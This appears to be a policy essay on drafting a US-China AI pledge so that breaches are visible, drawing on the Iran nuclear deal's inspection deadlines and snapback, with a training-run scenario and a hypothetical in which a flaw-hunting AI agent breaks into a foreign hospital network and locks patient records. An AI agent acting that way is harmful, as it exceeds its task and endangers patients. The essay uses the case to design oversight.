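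## How could the pledge be worded so that breaking it shows?

A breach is easiest to see when the pledge specifies who must do what by when, and someone outside the government learns whether it happened. For example, if the pledge reads "Each side will admit listed inspectors within three days of a written request," the inspectors know by the fourth day whether they were admitted. Outsiders have no comparable way to check a pledge that "each side will cooperate in good faith." But specific wording also takes away excuses that even an honest government may someday want.

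### Nine clauses

No government has proposed a text, so the wordings in this table are illustrative. They assume that two countries make the pledge and that a small joint office logs requests and replies.

| Clause | Weak wording | Strong wording | What the strong wording costs the signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The government will not obstruct | The promise covers ministries, armed forces, companies and anyone else who runs AI chips on the state's territory | New laws, and responsibility for what private firms do |
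| Forbidden acts | No undue interference | The state will not refuse entry, miss a deadline, withhold or alter records, punish a witness, or block the joint office's posts or budget | The loss of slow, deniable ways to resist |
| Who may ask | A competent body, once one exists | Either government or the joint office may make up to 12 inspection requests a year, and no vote can stop one | Some requests will be attempts to spy |
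| Deadlines | As soon as practicable | Acknowledge an incident warning within 2 hours and an inspection request within 12; order companies to freeze records within 12 hours and send proof within 24; admit inspectors within 3 days | Officials on duty day and night, with little time to consult lawyers |
| Secrets | Subject to the protection of confidential information | The host may cover equipment and forbid copying under rules agreed beforehand, but must offer another way to answer the question | A rough idea of what it is hiding |
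| Exceptions | Except where national security requires | Only sites on a list exchanged at signature, plus one refusal a year that the head of government signs | A rival learns where the sensitive sites are |
| Explaining refusals | The parties may consult | Written reasons go to the joint office within 24 hours, and the office publishes the fact and date of the refusal | Public embarrassment, even when the reasons are good |
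| Staff and informants | The parties encourage openness | Nobody faces prosecution, dismissal or a travel ban for truthful answers to an authorised request, and inspectors may speak to each witness again a year later | Exceptions to secrecy laws |
| After a breach | The parties will discuss concerns | The other side may suspend the matching access until the host complies, and must then restore it within 7 days | The loss of access to the rival's sites |

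The deadline for freezing records matters more than the deadline for entry, because even inspectors who arrive within three days may find that a short run has finished and only its logs are left. The operator can send the joint office a hash of each log file, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so that it can later prove it kept the logs intact. A hash reveals almost nothing about a large file's contents, but it can't show that the logs were accurate in the first place, so inspectors would still need power readings or recording devices.

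Governments would probably dislike the list of exempt sites most. They could name districts instead of buildings, but that would exempt more than they need, and a general exception for national security would exempt almost everything. The single yearly refusal is a compromise that gives a president the kind of last resort Congress wrote into the chemical weapons law, but limits it to one public use a year.

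Retaliation against a witness may look like something else, such as a tax investigation. A second interview a year later would at least show whether the engineer was still free and employed.

A duty to explain refusals would probably work in the limited sense that governments would obey it, since every state that has cast a veto since 2022 has defended that veto in the General Assembly. The last clause keeps responses proportionate, so that a minor breach, such as returning a phone call an hour late, does not permanently end cooperation.

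### The 24-day limit in the Iran deal

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal set a time limit for settling disputes about access, while the IAEA's standard additional protocol sets none. The deal's participants were Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union.

If the IAEA suspected nuclear work at an undeclared site in Iran, it first had to explain its concern and ask for clarification. If the answer did not satisfy it, the IAEA could request access in writing, and Iran could propose another way to settle the matter. They had 14 days from the request to agree. If they did not, a Joint Commission of all eight participants had seven days to advise, by consensus or by five votes, on what Iran should do. Iran then had three days to comply, for a total of 24 days from the request.

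The voting rule meant that Iran, Russia and China together could not block the other five members. Nor could a member stall by failing to call a meeting, because the commission's rules, in EEAS's *Joint Commission*, required one within three calendar days of a request about access. The same arrangement would not work directly for a pledge between the United States and China, because each member of a two-member commission has a veto. The strong wording therefore lets a request stand without any vote.

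Even this careful text could be read in two ways. It says the commission would "advise" on the necessary means, and Carnegie Endowment (2015) took this to suggest that the powers would not decide for themselves what Iran had to do. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group that defended the deal, called the outcome a binding decision. The text also says Iran would carry out the necessary means within three days, which supports NIAC's reading, but the drafters could have avoided the dispute by writing "decide".

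Critics thought 24 days was too long. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* contrasts it with the "anytime/anywhere" access that experts from both American parties had urged. The opening exchange about the IAEA's concerns had no time limit, and Iran could have used it to question where inspectors got their information. The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Stall IAEA Inspectors More Than 78 Days Under Nuclear Deal* reaches its longer figure by adding the deal's later dispute procedures. Under the deal's timetable, a refusal on day 24 could have led to 35 more days of dispute and then 30 at the Security Council, so sanctions would have returned 89 days after the request for access.

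A delay of 24 days was tolerable for much nuclear work because traces of uranium can survive a clean-up. In AI, the same delay would leave time for eight consecutive three-day training runs like those in the earlier example. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage thinks a dangerous step in AI could conceivably take hours, minutes or even seconds, though the most dangerous work may take months. Only equipment already in place could detect a step that takes minutes.

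The IAEA does not appear to have taken any dispute through all 24 days before the deal broke down, so the limit was never tested.

### How snapback got round the veto

The deal's second procedure, known as snapback, concerned the Security Council, which lifted its sanctions on Iran as part of the deal. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed any resolution to do so.

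The negotiators therefore had the Council vote on continuing the sanctions relief rather than on restoring the sanctions. If a participant complained of "significant non-performance", the Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief. Otherwise, the old sanctions came back automatically. Any permanent member could bring them back by vetoing the resolution, and no other member could veto their return.

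Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day snapback process on 28 August 2025. They cited Iran's cuts to IAEA monitoring and its stock of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). They had offered Iran more time if it restored inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but Iran did not take up the offer.

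On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions relief. Mishra (2025) reports that only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan were in favour. A week later, a Russian and Chinese draft to delay the sanctions by six months won the same four votes. Both drafts fell well short of the nine votes required, so nobody needed a veto to block them. The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September, the time announced in Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025).

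Russia and China do not accept that this happened. With Iran, they argued that the three European governments had no standing to complain, because they had stopped keeping their side of the deal and had not exhausted its dispute procedure. The three countries also argued, in *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025), that the resolution behind the deal expired that day.

The second argument depends on the first. Under the deal, the resolution would expire after ten years only if the old sanctions had not returned by then, so if the European complaint was valid, the expiry date no longer mattered. It is harder to settle whether the complaint was valid, because the deal required a complainant to describe its good-faith efforts to use the dispute procedure but named nobody to judge whether those efforts were enough. In 2020, the United States tried to trigger snapback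 two years after leaving the deal, and most Council members refused to recognise the attempt. That gave the drafters some warning of how this could go wrong, but by then they could no longer easily change the text.

### What snapback left exposed

Snapback restored the sanctions on paper, along with a committee to oversee them and a panel of experts to monitor them. But appointing people to either body required Russian and Chinese consent. More than nine months into 2026, the committee still had no chair. In April the UN Secretariat proposed eight experts, and China and Russia rejected them all, diplomats told Massoud. The panel had therefore never begun work when the two countries vetoed its renewal in September, ending its mandate. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* confirms that its members were never approved.

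Pakistan's delegate said in March 2026 that the dispute was also delaying the choice of chairs for the Security Council's other committees, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

Western governments have started looking for ways to act outside the UN Security Council. On 1 October the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, announced plans for an "independent, multilateral panel" outside the Council to monitor sanctions on Iran (The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). Britain maintains that the sanctions bind every UN member. On 2 December Iran objected to a new report from the UN Secretary-General on resolution 2231 because, in its view, the resolution no longer exists (Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*).

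The sanctions did not bring the inspectors back either. In July 2026 the IAEA said it could no longer fully monitor Iran's programme. Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites had already disrupted the agency's work in June 2025, so it is hard to tell from this case whether snapback changes behaviour.

An AI pledge could apply the same reversal to appointments and money. If the two governments did not agree on a new head for the joint office within 30 days, the current one would stay. Last year's budget would continue unless both voted to cut it. The text would also have to specify whether a government that had broken the pledge could still complain. Letting it complain seems better, because in a long quarrel each side will accuse the other of breaking the pledge first.

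The automatic penalty is harder to copy. Neither Washington nor Beijing is under UN sanctions for AI, so there are none to restore. In a bilateral version, a complaint could make each side's access lapse unless both agreed to continue it, but then a government that wanted to escape inspections could file a complaint to end them. Suspending only the access that matches what was denied, and only while the breach lasts, would give that government less to gain from complaining.

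### Measures at home

To keep the strong version of the pledge, a government needs domestic powers as well as diplomacy, and rivals can look for those powers before any crisis. If a government signed but had passed no law granting them a year later, others would have reason to doubt its pledge.

The first requirement is a law that makes companies report serious incidents, keep records for a fixed period and obey orders to freeze those records or shut a system down. ARI, an American advocacy group, has proposed that AI developers disclose material changes within four business days. That may suit ordinary oversight, but a report of a Friday incident could arrive the following Thursday. A government that must acknowledge a foreign warning within two hours needs companies to report much faster, at least for ongoing incidents. Companies would bear much of the cost, and they may hesitate to report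 early guesses that could later count against them in court. The law could give prompt reports some protection from penalties, as Australia plans to do.

Each country also has to name a contact point, with a deputy and a telephone number that someone answers at night. OpenAI's warning to Australia sat for more than a day in an inbox for public tips. A monthly test call would show whether the contact point still worked.

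Visas are simple to settle in advance, and a state could use them to obstruct inspectors if they are left unsettled. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to issue long-term visas and to accept between 130 and 150 designated inspectors within nine months. It would generally accept people from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which excluded Americans. The United States and China would presumably insist on using their own nationals to inspect each other, so each would need the right to strike names off the other's list, but only before a request for access arrives.

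Joint exercises would reveal problems that are hard to see in the pledge's text. Officials could invent an incident, send a warning about it without advance notice, and time each step of the response. If the Chinese contact point could not reach a laboratory's managers, or an American company's lawyers refused to release a log, both governments would learn this before a real incident. The exercises would also show each government how the other responds. This is mostly harmless for warnings, but armed forces may object to rehearsing how they would shut down their own systems.

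### A treaty, two declarations or one memorandum

A binding treaty would be the hardest kind of pledge to abandon quietly, and it would let a wronged state lawfully take countermeasures. It would also take the longest to put in place. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it, and the president opposes global regulation of AI. By the time the treaty took effect, its deadlines and thresholds might be out of date.

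Parallel declarations are the fastest kind of pledge to make, as the nuclear withdrawals of 1991 showed, but each government writes its own, so the terms may differ. If two declarations set different deadlines, for example, a late reply might breach one and satisfy the other. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that after the Beijing summit in May 2026, China announced the AI dialogue as a formal outcome while Washington had issued no matching statement. The Center for American Progress wanted Trump and Xi to issue a joint statement after their September talks, but the governments published separate lists.

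Named officials from both countries sign a bilateral memorandum, which has one text in both languages. Its annexes can hold telephone numbers, visa lists and reporting forms, which officials can update without going back to a legislature. The next president could still abandon the memorandum immediately. It should state whether it is legally binding, and both sides should publish it, since only the two governments can see a breach of a secret memorandum.

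A published memorandum looks like the best choice for incident warnings. But neither a memorandum nor a presidential declaration can give a foreign inspector the right to enter a private American data centre against its owner's wishes. Congress would have to pass a law to grant that right, whatever form the international promise took.

### A suspected training run

Suppose two countries have agreed to declare all training runs above 10²² FLOP. A company in one of them, the host country, secretly begins a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at a declared site with 10,000 chips. A day later, an engineer tips off the other country, which asks to inspect. The days in this table count from that request.

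| Day | Under the weak wording | Under the strong wording | Who can see a breach of the strong wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The host has no duty to reply | The host acknowledges within 12 hours and orders the company to keep its records | The asking state and the joint office |
| 1 | Officials study the request | Hashes of the logs arrive at the joint office | The same two, if nothing arrives |
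| 2 | The run ends | The run ends | Nobody |
| 3 | The host says visas are on the way | Inspectors with standing visas reach the gate | The inspectors, if guards turn them away |
| 4 | No change | Written reasons for any refusal are due, and the joint office publishes the refusal | The public |
| 10 | The company deletes old logs as a matter of routine | Inspectors compare the logs with the hashes and with power readings | The inspectors, if the files have changed |
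| 24 | Inspectors enter and find clean machines | If the host still refuses, the asking state has suspended the matching access | The public |

Under the weak wording, no breach becomes visible. The asking state has only a suspicion and a three-week delay to point to, and the host can cite the visit on day 24 as proof that it cooperated. Under the strong wording, a host that stays silent misses a deadline within a day.

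It doesn't stop the run, which ends on day 2 either way. It also fails if the company wrote false logs from the start and no independent meter contradicts them, or if the run takes place at an undeclared site. In the second case, the host would reply on time that it knew of no such site and would seem to have kept its word.

The request could also expose the engineer. Few people may know the run's start date, so a request that includes it narrows the list of suspects. Under the Iran deal, the IAEA had to give its reasons in writing and share relevant information. An AI pledge should probably require a precise question but not the evidence behind it, and let the asking state ask about a wider range of dates than it needs. This makes frivolous requests easier, which is one reason for the yearly limit.

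### A hospital goes dark

Suppose a company in one country, the host country, runs an agent that searches for software flaws. The agent gets into a hospital network abroad and locks the patient records. Surgeons postpone operations and nurses switch to paper. Within hours, the affected state's response team traces the traffic to the host country and sends it a warning.

| Time after the warning | Under the weak wording | Under the strong wording | Who can see a breach of the strong wording |
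|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | The host may answer when it likes | The host's duty officer acknowledges, without accepting blame | The affected state's duty officer |
| 12 hours | An official telephones the company | The host orders the company to stop the agent and freeze its records | The affected state, if no confirmation comes, and the hospital, if the traffic continues |
| Day 1 | The host says it has no information | The host sends proof that the records are frozen, and says which system was involved and whether it is still running | The affected state and the joint office |
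| Day 3 | The company's lawyers advise silence | Investigators with standing visas arrive, and the company's engineers compare evidence with the hospital's | The investigators and the hospital's engineers |
| Day 14 | The company completes its own inquiry and tells the host | Investigators have read the records and questioned staff under managed access | The investigators, and the public if the joint office reports a refusal |
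| Day 30 | The affected state reads about the cause in a newspaper | The two governments publish a joint account, or explain why they can't | The public |

Under the weak version of the pledge, the host could leave the hospital without help for two weeks and never lie. The affected state could not name a promise that the host had broken.

The 12-hour rule requires an order to stop the agent but deliberately does not require proof that every copy has stopped. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI found another related model running nine days after it stopped the tests. If the pledge required a complete shutdown in 12 hours, honest governments would regularly break it, and a deliberate breach would look no different. It would be more useful to require daily updates until the search for copies is finished.

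If the host's intelligence service instead ran the agent on purpose, the government might meet every deadline and still lie. The strong wording could require a signed answer on whether any state body controlled the system. A false answer would not be visible at once, but if a defector or a leaked file later exposed it, the government could not claim to have misunderstood the question.

### Warnings first, inspections later?

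Many of the practical proposals begin with incidents and leave verification for later. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the two countries start by sharing limited information on emerging threats and on good practice in detecting dangerous abilities. A warning reveals much less than an inspection, and officials who have answered each other's calls for a year may find it easier to discuss data centres. Scher and colleagues, who want far stricter rules than either government does, also propose reaching them in stages.

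The test ban of 1963 is the best reason for doubt. It left out underground tests, the category that needed inspectors, as War on the Rocks stresses in applying the episode to AI. A full ban did not open for signature until 1996. Fallout had frightened the public, and the partial ban ended most of it from members' tests, so it may have removed the pressure for a full ban. But a full ban may not have been available in 1963, in which case the choice was between a partial treaty and none.

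An incident channel could have the same effect. After the first successful warning, the two presidents could claim that they had dealt with AI risk, and neither would need to open a data centre to inspectors. Companies and armed forces that dislike inspections could recommend the channel as an easy alternative.

Scher and colleagues also warn that the longer states delay, the more likely it is that chips will spread and that AI will speed up its own development, either of which could make verification much harder. AI Frontiers argues that there is no need to wait for new technology, since auditors could start work inside the major companies now. It also sees growing support. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing frontier development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message.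 However, support for developing tools does not imply consent to Chinese auditors inside the companies, and neither government has offered such consent.

Insisting on inspections first would probably achieve nothing at present, so it makes sense to begin with warnings. The pledge is less likely to stop there if its first text sets out the next steps and their dates. The duties to warn could start at signature, followed by a joint exercise within six months and a trial visit to one civilian data centre in each country within a year. Meanwhile, scientists from both sides could test monitoring devices together, a kind of joint research that Shih and colleagues discuss.

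A trial visit to a site the host has chosen would show whether visas, escorts and rules on secrets work in practice, though it would reveal little about compliance. Everyone would know the date, so they would notice if a government cancelled. The warnings should continue even if the visit is cancelled, because both countries need them with or without inspections.
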